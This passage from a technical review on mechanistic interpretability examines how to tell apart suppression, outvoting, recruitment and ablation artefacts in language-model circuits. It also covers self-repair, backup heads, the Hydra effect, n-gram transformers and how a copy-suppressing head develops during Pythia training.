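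Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a different kind of default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Features are patterns of activity in the model that often correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default and push the model towards declining. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and things, inhibit them and allow an answer. The researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on a question about an invented person, which made the model give a made-up answer.

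In this case, the inhibition acts on the features behind the refusal and does not directly lower the score of words such as "sorry". Removing the familiar-name features should switch on the "can't answer" features. Under the definitions used here, that is recruitment, although "suppressed default" is also a natural description.

The word "suppress" has a similar ambiguity in research on repetition. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) asked twelve models to complete sentences such as "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or". When the context gave no reason to name a country twice, Pythia 70M tended to repeat the most recent one, Germany, while larger models generally avoided repetition. Boguraev and colleagues describe the larger models as suppressing the copy mechanism, but they propose that induction heads attend to the earlier country only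 when the context makes a repeat sensible. If the heads never copy the word, they don't raise its score, so there is no increase for another component to reverse.

### Measuring each component's contribution

The most direct test for suppression uses the fact that the final vector is a sum. The contribution of component A to the heuristic's token, relative to an unrelated one, is

contribution = A(x) · (w(h) − w(u)) / s

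Here w(h) and w(u) are the two tokens' vectors in W_U, with any learned scaling from the normalisation folded in, and s is the normalisation divisor from the intact run. Adding up the contributions of a circuit's components shows whether the circuit was suppressing the heuristic's token in the intact model.

In the invented example, all five cases below begin with logits of 14, 11 and 8 and end with a logit difference of −1.

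| Explanation | Circuit adds to the right token | Circuit adds to the heuristic's token | Logits after removal | Why the heuristic's token gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0 | −4 | 14, 15, 8 | The circuit's −4 has gone |
| Outvoting | +4 | 0 | 10, 11, 8 | It does not gain |
| Half of each | +2 | −2 | 12, 13, 8 | The circuit's −2 has gone |
| Recruitment | +2 | 0 | 12, 13, 8 | The heuristic's components add 2 more |
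| Artefact | +2 | 0 | 12, 13, 8 | The replacement adds 2 |

The last three cases have identical logits after the removal, so distinguishing them requires the contributions, even with a good reference token. A clearly negative contribution from the circuit to the heuristic's token rules out pure outvoting, while a contribution near zero rules out direct suppression by the circuit's components. If the heuristic's components contribute as much in the intact model as in the ablated one, recruitment cannot explain the new answer.

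A positive contribution to the heuristic's answer would be strong evidence that the circuit was not suppressing the heuristic. This could plausibly happen for sequences in GPT-2 Small, where head 9.1 promotes the next number but often also promotes the last number.

In each fully trained Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin selected the head with the largest measured contribution to keeping the right name ahead. That head could equally have been promoting the right name, so they also measured where it attends and how it affects the repeated name.

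| Model | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Direct contribution to the repeated name | Fall in logit difference when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

All three heads lower the repeated name, which rules out pure outvoting. But the size of a head's contribution poorly predicts the effect of removing it. The head in Pythia 1B has the largest negative contribution, yet removing it has the smallest effect. This may be because the head also lowers the right name, because the average output that replaced it retains part of the suppression, or because later components compensate. A negative contribution is good evidence that a head is a suppressor, but measuring how much the model depends on that head requires an ablation.

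The calculation also misses suppression that works through other components. Most of L10H7's effect on the loss is direct, so the calculation suits it unusually well. But the heads that detect a repeated name in GPT-2 Small mainly shift the attention of later heads, so measuring their direct contribution to the score for "John" reveals little about their role. A researcher can test for an indirect route by cutting only the connection from the circuit to a suspected suppressor. If the score for the heuristic's token then rises, the circuit was lowering it through that suppressor.

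A second suppressor can also compensate for the loss of the first. When L10H7 is removed, head L11H10 often lowers the copied token's logit more than usual, which is a form of self-repair. The logit of the heuristic's token might then barely rise, even though the intact model was suppressing it. Removing both heads avoids this false negative.

### Removing the circuit and the heuristic together

If a known pathway produces the fallback, disabling that pathway should stop the fallback. Testing this takes four runs: the intact model, the model without the circuit, the model without the heuristic's pathway, and the model with neither. The figures below continue the invented example and show how far the heuristic's token leads the unrelated one.

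| Explanation | Intact | Circuit removed | Heuristic's pathway removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of whatever is copied | +3 | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| Outvoting | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Recruitment | +3 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Artefact | +3 | +5 | 0 | +2 |

The last column is the most useful for detecting an artefact. If the heuristic's token keeps a lead after both removals, the suspected pathway cannot be the only source of that lead. The replacement may have created it, or the model may have another pathway that follows the same rule. Changing the replacement method can help distinguish these explanations, because a second pathway should produce the lead whichever method the researcher uses.

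If the lead disappears, the heuristic's pathway was necessary for it. This is evidence against the lead being an artefact, but suppression, outvoting and recruitment all remain possible. The run without the circuit can distinguish outvoting from suppression and recruitment, because outvoting leaves the lead at +3.

The four runs can also distinguish two kinds of suppressor. L10H7 lowers a token because other components are promoting it, so removing the copying pathway leaves L10H7 with little to suppress. A component that lowered the number 3 on every prompt would still do so after the removal, and the lead in the third column would be −4 instead of 0.

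The right answer may return in the final run, when both the circuit and the heuristic are removed. Its token then leads the heuristic's by 6 in the suppression example and by 2 in the outvoting example. The lead is smaller in the outvoting example because removing an outvoting circuit also removes some of the right token's support. A large recovery would mean that the circuit was not the main source of the right answer and mattered mostly because it suppressed the heuristic.

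Removing both the circuit and the heuristic's pathway disables more of the model than removing either alone, so the fallback could disappear because of general damage. The appropriate control removes the circuit and a matched random set of components the same size as the heuristic's pathway. If the fallback survives this control but not the joint removal, general damage is an unlikely explanation. The test also requires the circuit and the pathway to be separate. If they share heads, it is better to cut individual connections.

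### Changing the copied token at its source

Suppose an ablated model answers 3 after "1 2 3", and a few heads appear to be copying the last number. These heads might pass on whichever number came last, or they might raise the probability of 3 regardless of the input.

An attention head's attention weights determine where it reads from, and its value vectors determine what it reads there. A researcher can keep the attention weights and replace the value vectors at the last number with those from a prompt that has an 8 in that position. If the heads are copying, they will now promote 8. If the model still answers 3, copying by these heads cannot explain the answer, and a fixed preference for 3 or an artefact becomes more likely.

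Dahiya and Blondin ran this test on early versions of four Pythia models, when the models favour the repeated name. They selected the heads using separate prompts, then changed the value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name so that those heads received the other name. The heads' contribution moved away from the repeated name and towards the substituted one in all four models. The three-name margin improved by between 0.212 and 0.972.

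These gains do not isolate the harm done by copying, because the heads stop raising the wrong name's logit and start raising the other candidate's at the same time. The direction of the change is more informative, because a head that raised the repeated name's logit for a reason other than copying would not switch to a name substituted at the source.

Editing the text is simpler than swapping values but less specific. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second mention in the prompt, they changed the name there and also removed the repetition. Every component could respond to either change, whereas the value swap alters only what the selected heads read.

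To test for recruitment, the researcher can run the same swap in the intact and ablated models and measure the copying heads' direct contributions. If the swap moves 7 points of support from "3" to "8" in both models, the copying pathway was equally active before the circuit was removed, which rules out recruitment. If it moves 1 point in the intact model and 7 in the ablated one, the pathway became much more active after the removal.

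Copy suppression can also be tested in the intact model. L10H7 can lower a predicted token only by attending to an earlier occurrence of it, and "1 2 3" contains no 8. If the copying heads promote an 8, it should therefore largely escape suppression and lead an unrelated number by close to the full 7 points, compared with 3 points for the original token. This prediction assumes that no other suppressor lowers the 8. If the heuristic is outvoted instead, the 8 should have about the same lead as the original token.

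### Strengthening the suspected suppressor

If a component suppresses the heuristic, strengthening it should push the heuristic's token further down, the opposite of the effect expected from removing it. The simplest method is to multiply the component's output by a factor g, where 0 removes it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it.

| Factor g | Logits with a suppressing circuit | Logits with an outvoting circuit | Logit difference in both |
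|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14, 15, 8 | 10, 11, 8 | −1 |
| 1 | 14, 11, 8 | 14, 11, 8 | +3 |
| 2 | 14, 7, 8 | 18, 11, 8 | +7 |

Strengthening a component has the same effect on the logit difference between the right token and the heuristic's token whether the component suppresses the heuristic or only promotes the right token. Comparing both with an unrelated reference token distinguishes the two explanations. Strengthening a component that suppresses the heuristic lowers the heuristic's token relative to the reference token, while strengthening one that promotes the right token raises only that token. If the heuristic's token does not fall relative to the reference token as the component's output is scaled up, and later components are not compensating, the component does not suppress the heuristic on those prompts.

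Large factors bring back the problem of artefacts. Doubling an output can take it outside the range that later components met in training, and it can also increase the normalisation divisor. Small steps, such as factors of 0.75, 1 and 1.25, are easier to interpret, and a steady fall in the heuristic's token across all three is more convincing than a large change at 2. It also helps to leave the component's average output alone and scale only the part that varies with the prompt:

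μ + gδ(x)

This keeps the constant part from growing with the signal of interest. Scaling matched random components by the same factors shows how much of the change comes from making any output larger.

Dahiya and Blondin strengthened a suppressor by a different method, copying the trained parameters of the suppressing head from each mature model into the same head of the early model, where that head does almost nothing. They changed nothing else, and the early model computed its own activations. The average logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849 at 160 million parameters, from −0.702 to +1.876 at 410 million and from −0.543 to +0.984 at one billion. The right name then outranked the repeated one on 69, 89 and 81 per cent of prompts respectively.

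Transplanting one head's learned parameters was thus enough to reverse the average preference in all three models, which is strong evidence that the head can counteract the early bias. The transplant avoids inserting an oversized output, although the early model's other components never trained alongside the mature head. The results are logit differences, so they alone do not prove that the repeated name's logit fell. A head that promoted the right name could also produce them. Suppression is more likely because the head contributes negatively to the repeated name in the mature model. Measuring both names' logits against an unrelated name's, before and after the transplant, would show whether the head suppressed the repeated name.

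## How the remaining components compensate

After a circuit is removed, later components may restore part of the right token's score. The model may therefore show no fallback, even if it contains a heuristic that could supply an answer.

Suppose that after "1 2 3" the logits are 9 for "4" and 6 for "3", and the counting circuit contributes 4 points of the logit for "4". If nothing else changed, removing the circuit would lower that logit to 5, and the model would answer "3". If later components add back 2 points, the logit is 7 and the model still gives the right answer.

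### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head's direct effect on a token is the amount that its own output adds to the token's logit, with every other component's output held fixed. The total effect of removing the head is the change in that logit when later components are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

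self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Removing the head takes away that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2:

self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The rest of the model has restored 60 per cent of the head's contribution. If the logit had fallen by 0.7 instead, the result would have been −0.2. Rushing and Nanda regard a negative result as breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

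"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, replacing one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in the later layers, the remaining components made up for some of the loss on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes they added more than the head had originally contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction. The average could therefore be high even if the repair failed on a group of prompts and the model fell back on a simpler rule for them.

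### Backup heads in the repeated-name circuit

After removing the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads that then had the most direct influence on the logit difference. They named these the Backup Name Mover Heads and examined what they do in the intact model. Four closely resemble the Name Mover Heads. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. The last two copy the repeated name, one mainly from its first mention and the other from its second. They promote John in the example prompt, so they are natural candidates for the pathway that produces a fallback to the repeated name.

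Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads contribute when the three main Name Mover Heads are missing.

| | Intact model | Without the three Name Mover Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |

Removing the Name Mover Heads again, while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backup heads' response therefore helps preserve the right answer. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 points that these heads had gained, possibly because the other later components could still change their outputs.

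Even with the backup heads held fixed, the logit difference is about 1.72, which makes the right name more than five times as probable as the repeated one. The backup heads' response alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of a fallback. The heads that signal which name to avoid are still in place, and the backup heads probably use that signal too. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backup heads began to copy names as well. Removing the signal as well as the heads that act on it would better show what the model does without the repeated-name rule.

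Backup heads are hard to find in the intact model, because a head that contributes nothing until another fails looks the same as an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues therefore rank heads by how much more they matter after the removal:

growth = effect of removing the head once the Name Movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A known backup head ranked above another head chosen at random about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the first figure to 40 per cent. The backup heads' growth is therefore specific to losing the Name Mover Heads.

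Freezing the eight heads with the most growth lowered the logit difference by 0.90, more than freezing the eight documented backups did, so the documented list may be missing some important heads. In twelve tests covering four kinds of circuit, the ranking by growth agreed only weakly with measured repair (average rank agreement 0.12). The ranking is more useful for finding candidate backups than for estimating how much each one compensates.

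### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can compensate when a whole earlier layer is disabled in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured each later layer's direct effect on the token that the intact model ranked first.

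In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute much more to the top token's logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLP layers, which tended to lower the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

These two responses can be hard to tell apart in an ablation. For example, an early component might add 2 to a logit, and a later component might either cancel that contribution or replace it when it is missing.

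| Later component | Total in the intact model | Total without the early component |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the early one | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Replaces the early one | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Removing the early component leaves the total unchanged whether the later component cancels its effect or acts as its backup, so the early component looks unimportant either way. The two cases differ in the intact model, where the later component contributes −2 if it cancels and 0 if it is a backup.

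Compensation was strongest in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, where the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Attention compensated more than MLP layers did after early ablations, and less after later ones. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of the 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers. At that layer, a straight line relating the lost contribution to the response accounted for 92 per cent of the variation, which shows how predictable the compensation was rather than how complete it was.

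Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, is not necessary for self-repair, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. Dropout might still have helped produce the backup heads in GPT-2, as Wang and colleagues had suggested.

### Rescaling and a few strong neurons

Some self-repair requires no response from any later head or neuron, because a fall in the normalisation divisor is enough to raise the right token's logit. With S as the divisor before the removal and S′ as the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

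change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 points above the vocabulary average, the head contributes 0.5 of those points, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then

0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.21

A 2 per cent difference in the divisor is enough to produce 0.29 points of self-repair, almost the same as in the published example. But rescaling cannot reverse a logit difference, so it does not help the model choose the right token.

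Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 per cent of tokens on which one head in Pythia 160M contributed most. The divisor fell on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, 99 per cent when they used the average output and all of them when they used zeros. Across models and many layers, rescaling restored around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They advise treating this figure as a rough indication because the individual percentages were so unstable that they had to limit each one to between 0 and 100.

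A few MLP neurons can also provide much of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda studied neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution and cancel less of it when the head is missing. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer restored at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. The important neurons differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Freezing a fixed list of neurons could therefore miss much of the compensation, so freezing the whole layer is safer.

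### Suppressors that relax

When the Name Mover Heads are missing in the repeated-name task, GPT-2 Small's two copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to Mary less and lower that name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues calculated how much of the total self-repair each later head accounts for:

share = (head's contribution after the ablation − its contribution before) / sum of these changes over all later heads

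The two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent. The backup heads compensated in the opposite way, by attending to the name more and raising its logit.

The suppressing heads may matter more than this share suggests. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), removing both of them shifted GPT-2 Small towards the right name by 2.270 points, but removing them together with the three Name Mover Heads shifted it by only 0.136. By subtraction, removing the Name Mover Heads when the suppressing heads are already gone shifts the model away from the right name by 2.134 points. Gong and colleagues found a shift of only 0.28 with the suppressing heads in place. The two experiments used different prompts and procedures, so the comparison is rough.

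*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both responses in Pythia 410M. The study removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text. As it removed them one by one, the backup response increased and copy suppression fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads also reduced copy suppression, but the backup heads barely responded. Backup heads therefore seem to depend on other effects of the removal, and cutting a single connection may not reveal these heads.

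#### Is all compensation the release of an opposing force?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a steady influence that was present before the ablation. They varied a neuron's dose, from +1 for the intact signal to 0 for no signal and beyond, and measured how much each later neuron, or other small unit, supported the right true-or-false verdict:

support = b + γ × dose

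The constants b and γ differ between units. A unit's support would stay flat and then rise if the unit switched on only after most of the signal was gone, or follow a straight line if the unit responded in proportion to the signal.

Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning support grew as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted support at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. In GPT-2 Small's repeated-name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could affect followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

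These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, but a negative slope does not mean that a component suppresses the right answer in the intact model. If b is 1.68 and γ is −1.11, support is 0.57 at a dose of +1 and 1.68 at a dose of 0. Both values are positive, and they match the backup heads' contributions in Gong and colleagues' experiment. A straight line can therefore describe a component that supports the right answer more as the dose falls, as well as one that suppresses it less.

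Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30 per cent. The two studies used different interventions, and swapping a neuron's value does not necessarily make the final vector smaller. Also, most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one true-or-false task and one position in the prompt.

#### Why a relaxing suppressor can look like fallback

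Copy suppression affects tokens that are already in the prompt. In the repeated-name task, the right answer is one of those tokens, so weaker suppression helps restore it. In counting, the right answer is usually a new number, so weaker suppression can instead make the model more likely to repeat the last number in the prompt, which looks like a fallback to copying.

Suppose the circuit adds 4 to the logit of "4" and 2 to that of "3", while a separate suppressor subtracts 4 from the logit of "3". With the circuit intact, the logit of "4" is 9 and that of "3" is 6. Removing the circuit without changing the suppressor lowers them to 5 and 4, so the model still answers "4". If the suppressor subtracts only 1 after the removal, the logit of "3" is 7 instead, and the model answers "3".

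The output has shifted towards the copying rule's answer, although no copying head contributes more than before. The circuit was even promoting "3" directly. Because the suppressor responds to copied tokens in general, removing an unrelated circuit might produce the same shift. A researcher can test this explanation by fixing the suppressor's output at its value in the intact model. If the repetition disappears, the suppressor's response caused it.

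### Spare copies among induction heads

A model may still give the right answer after an ablation because other components were already doing the same work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested this for induction, using the repeated blocks of random tokens described earlier. It grouped each model's heads by how strongly their weights connect them, then chose the group with the most induction heads. The table shows what percentage of the improvement on the second block each ablation destroyed. The random removals take out as many heads as the whole group contains, all from outside it.

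| Model | Five strongest induction heads | Rest of the group | Whole group | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

A figure above 100 means the damaged model predicted the second block worse than the first. For the five strongest heads, the highest figure, 63.7 per cent, comes from GPT-Neo and is unreliable because random removals were also very damaging in that model. Without GPT-Neo, the highest figure is 60.8 per cent.

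The clearest sign of redundancy is in GPT-2 Small. Removing its main previous-token head destroyed only 1.9 per cent of the improvement, and removing 24 other heads from the group destroyed 13.5 per cent, but removing all 25 destroyed 72.9 per cent. Some of the 24 can probably do the previous-token head's job, so removing either set alone greatly underestimates how much that job matters.

These results don't show whether the remaining heads changed their outputs. Rushing and Nanda remark informally that induction and previous-token heads did not seem to undergo self-repair. Both observations could be right. If ten heads each add 1 to a copied token's logit lead over the only alternative, removing five reduces the lead from 10 to 5. The token's probability falls only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent, even though no remaining head has changed its output.

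A theoretical result also explains why a task may have no unique circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with few connections in common can each preserve a model's accuracy if their contributions to the output are close enough. The proof treats the model as locally linear and assumes that two such sets of connections exist.

A model that still gives the right answer after a circuit is removed is not necessarily using the same rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that models can contain several imperfect copies of one algorithm, or different algorithms for the same task. A damaged model that still answers 4 after "1 2 3" might be using a second counting circuit or adding one to the last number. A prompt such as "2 4 6" would distinguish the two.

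### Freezing later components, then letting them respond

A researcher can distinguish between self-repair, a redundant copy and a fallback by removing the circuit twice. The first time, later components are frozen at the outputs they produced in the intact model. The second time, they are free to respond to the removal.

1. Run the intact model and save the output of every later component, along with the final normalisation divisor.
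2. Remove the circuit while holding all the saved values fixed. Record the logits of the right token, the heuristic's token and an unrelated token.
3. Let only the divisor change. Any difference from the previous run comes from rescaling.
4. Let the later components respond as well. Any further difference comes from their responses and the effect of those responses on the divisor.
5. Freeze the suspected backup heads, suppressors and late MLP layers one group at a time, leaving everything else free, to find out which group causes the change.
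6. Repeat the comparison with a matched random control, because some later components may respond to any damage.

In all the invented results below, the intact model's logits are 9 for "4", 6 for "3" and 2 for "8", and the divisor stays the same.

| Explanation | "4", "3", "8" with later components frozen | "4", "3", "8" with later components free |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 5, 6, 2 | 7, 6, 2 |
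| Redundant copy | 7, 6, 2 | 7, 6, 2 |
| Fallback to a rule already present | 5, 6, 2 | 5, 6, 2 |
| Fallback caused by a relaxed suppressor | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 7, 2 |

In the self-repair row, the model would answer 3 if later components could not respond. This suggests that the heuristic's contribution was already large enough to determine the answer, but the model does not fall back on the heuristic in the free run. Removing the backup heads together with the circuit would test whether the heuristic can then determine the answer.

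In the redundant-copy row, the right answer ranks first in both runs because other components continue to support it. In the third row, the heuristic's token ranks first in both runs.

Freezing every other component works best when the removed components act directly on the logits. The heads that detect a repeated name act mainly through the Name Mover Heads, so if a researcher removes the detecting heads but freezes the Name Mover Heads, the output will hardly change and the circuit will look irrelevant. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in early layers, which had large total effects but almost no direct effect. For such circuits, the researcher should freeze only the suspected compensating components outside the circuit's known route to the output, and let the components on that route change.

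## How circuits develop on top of simpler heuristics

Language models tend to learn simple rules first and more accurate ones later. If a circuit works by suppressing a rule the model learned earlier, removing the circuit might make the model behave as it did before the circuit formed. Researchers can check this in models such as Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training).

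### A transformer that is certain to fall back

In one kind of transformer, removing an attention head provably leaves it following a simpler rule. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) chose the weights of a small two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes an n-gram estimate from counts in the prompt. The n-gram rules described earlier use counts from the training data instead.

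For an n-gram estimate, the first layer has n − 1 heads, and head k copies into each position the token k places before it. The second layer has a single head, which attends to earlier positions whose preceding tokens match the end of the prompt. The prediction is the average of the tokens at those positions.

A trigram estimate needs two first-layer heads. If the prompt ends at position T, the second layer gives position j the score

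score(j) = c × (match of token j − 1 with token T + match of token j − 2 with token T − 1)

Each match counts as 1 or 0, and c is a large constant. The softmax then gives almost all the attention to the positions with the highest score.

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and the prompt is

A B C C B A C B A A B

The last two tokens are "A B". That pair occurred once before, and C followed it, so the intact model predicts C. Without head 2, the second layer can match only the final B. The three earlier Bs were followed by C, A and A, so the model predicts A instead.

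| First-layer heads left | What the model matches | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "A B" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | "B" | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| None | nothing | 36% | 36% | 27% |

Removing head 1 and keeping head 2 gives the bottom row. The second layer has access to token T − 1 only if head 1 has copied it to the end of the prompt, so without head 1 both comparisons fail and the model attends equally to every position. The estimate gets shorter one step at a time only if the researcher removes the furthest heads first.

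In this model, replacing head 2's output with zeros has the same effect as replacing it with one average vector at every position. The average adds the same amount to every score, which does not change the softmax output. Using outputs from another prompt would be worse, because they would give each position false information about what came before it.

This is a clear case of fallback, but no rival rule was being suppressed. The probability of A rises from 0 to 67 per cent, even though head 2 only made one position a better match than the others and never wrote anything against A. The same second-layer head computes whichever estimate its inputs allow, so there was no separate bigram circuit.

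### Training passes through the same rules

Small transformers trained on this task learn the shorter estimates before the longer ones. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depended on the one before. The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had occurred in the prompt, and then switched quickly to using bigrams.

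The intermediate rule, which uses single-token frequencies, seemed to delay the better rule, which uses bigrams. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token frequencies were useless, the models learned bigrams faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

The later work by Varre and colleagues covers n-grams of any length and explains why training stalls at the shorter ones. Training adjusts each weight according to

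gradient = average of (predicted − true probabilities) · (change in log prediction per unit change in the weight)

At the bigram solution, the second factor depends on the last token of the prompt but not on the tokens before it. Across all prompts that end in B, the model underestimates the probability of C after some pairs and overestimates it after others, and these errors average to zero. No small change to any weight improves the prediction, so the model stays at this solution for a long time. Strictly, this holds only in the limit of infinitely long prompts and infinitely large weights.

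Early in the training of a trigram model with two first-layer heads, both heads attended equally to all earlier tokens. Both then shifted to the previous token, which gives a bigram estimate, and later one of them moved to the token two places back. Disabling that head in the finished model should restore the bigram predictions. But the bigram checkpoint had two heads attending to the previous token, and the ablated model would have only one. An ablated model can therefore make the same predictions as an earlier checkpoint with a different mechanism.

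### Pythia's early preference for the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin's study of the repeated-name task provides the most detailed evidence on this question from models trained on ordinary text. In Pythia 160M, the share of prompts on which the right name outranks the repeated one starts near half, falls to 31.7 per cent by step 2,000 of 143,000, and then rises to almost 100 per cent. At the low point, the average logit difference is −0.753. The 410-million and one-billion-parameter models have similar low points of 29.3 and 36.3 per cent.

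The model's average loss on a sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the model was not getting worse in general.

The dip also appeared in other training runs and with other sentences. In nine other runs at the same size, with different random seeds, data order or starting weights, the lowest accuracy averaged 27.7 per cent. On 34 hand-written prompts with varied wording, the early 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name 2.9 per cent of the time. With names two tokens long, the figure was 7.5 per cent at step 2,000 and 93.3 per cent at the end of training.

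The early model tends to rank the repeated name above the other name, but it seldom ranks either first, so it usually answers with neither. Any comparison with an ablated model has to account for this.

#### The source-swap test

To find out whether the early model copies the repeated name or something else raises that name's score, Dahiya and Blondin first looked for harmful heads. In Pythia 160M, they counted 21 of the 144 heads as harmful because replacing any one of them raised the correct name's probability and increased its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated one.

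They then ran the value swap described earlier, so that these heads read the other name at the first mention of the repeated name.

| Model at its low point | Change in the repeated name's logit | Change in the substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.364 | +0.417 |

The support moves to the new name in all three models, as copying predicts.

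The choice of heads also matters, at least in the released 160-million-parameter model. Replacing the selected heads with neutral averages improved the logit difference by 1.092, while doing the same to 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. The result was much less decisive in a comparison model of the same size, where replacing the selected heads gave an improvement of 0.319 and the best of the 200 control sets gave 0.316.

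Two other explanations fit the results less well. Two mentions of a name raised its logit by less than the sum of their separate effects, whereas a bonus for names seen twice would have raised it by more. The early model does carry a signal at the second mention that the name has occurred before, but this signal was apparently already helping a little, because subtracting it lowered accuracy further, from 31.7 to 23.0 per cent at the largest dose.

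### The suppressing head develops later

In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, head 9 of layer 8 matters most for keeping the correct name's logit above the repeated name's. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin traced this head back through training.

| Training step | Attention to the second mention | Direct contribution to the repeated name |
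|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head does almost nothing when the model is most often wrong, and it becomes active as accuracy recovers. The timing alone could be a coincidence, since thousands of other things change between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The transplant described earlier, which copies the mature head's weights into the early model, is a much better test. Its success can be expressed as

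gap closed = (LD after the transplant − early LD) / (mature LD − early LD)

In the 160-million-parameter model, this is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3 per cent. The figure is 67.9 per cent at 410 million parameters and 40.5 per cent at one billion.

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed −4.7, 10.7 and 5.9 per cent of the gap in the same three models, so the benefit of mature weights depends on which heads receive them. The random choice excluded the heads that most strongly promote the right name.

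The early head also differs from the mature one in more than the strength of its output. Multiplying that output by 16 only moved the 160-million-parameter model from −0.753 to −0.535. Training changed where the head attends and what it writes there, and scaling the output could not reproduce either change.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the share of the gap closed rose from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent when the eight heads that most promote the right name were transplanted along with the mature head. The trained model therefore relies on promoting the right name as well as suppressing the wrong one.

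### The trained model without its suppressing head

If the suppressing head were the only difference between the trained model and the early one, removing it should bring back the preference for the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with its average in the three Pythia models and in two independently trained versions of GPT-2 Small.

| Model | LD early in training | LD when fully trained | LD when fully trained, without the head |
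|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +3.790 | +1.131 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +3.093 | +1.337 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +3.226 | +1.634 |
| GPT-2 Small, first run | −1.475 | +3.408 | +1.480 |
| GPT-2 Small, second run | −1.741 | +3.647 | +2.142 |

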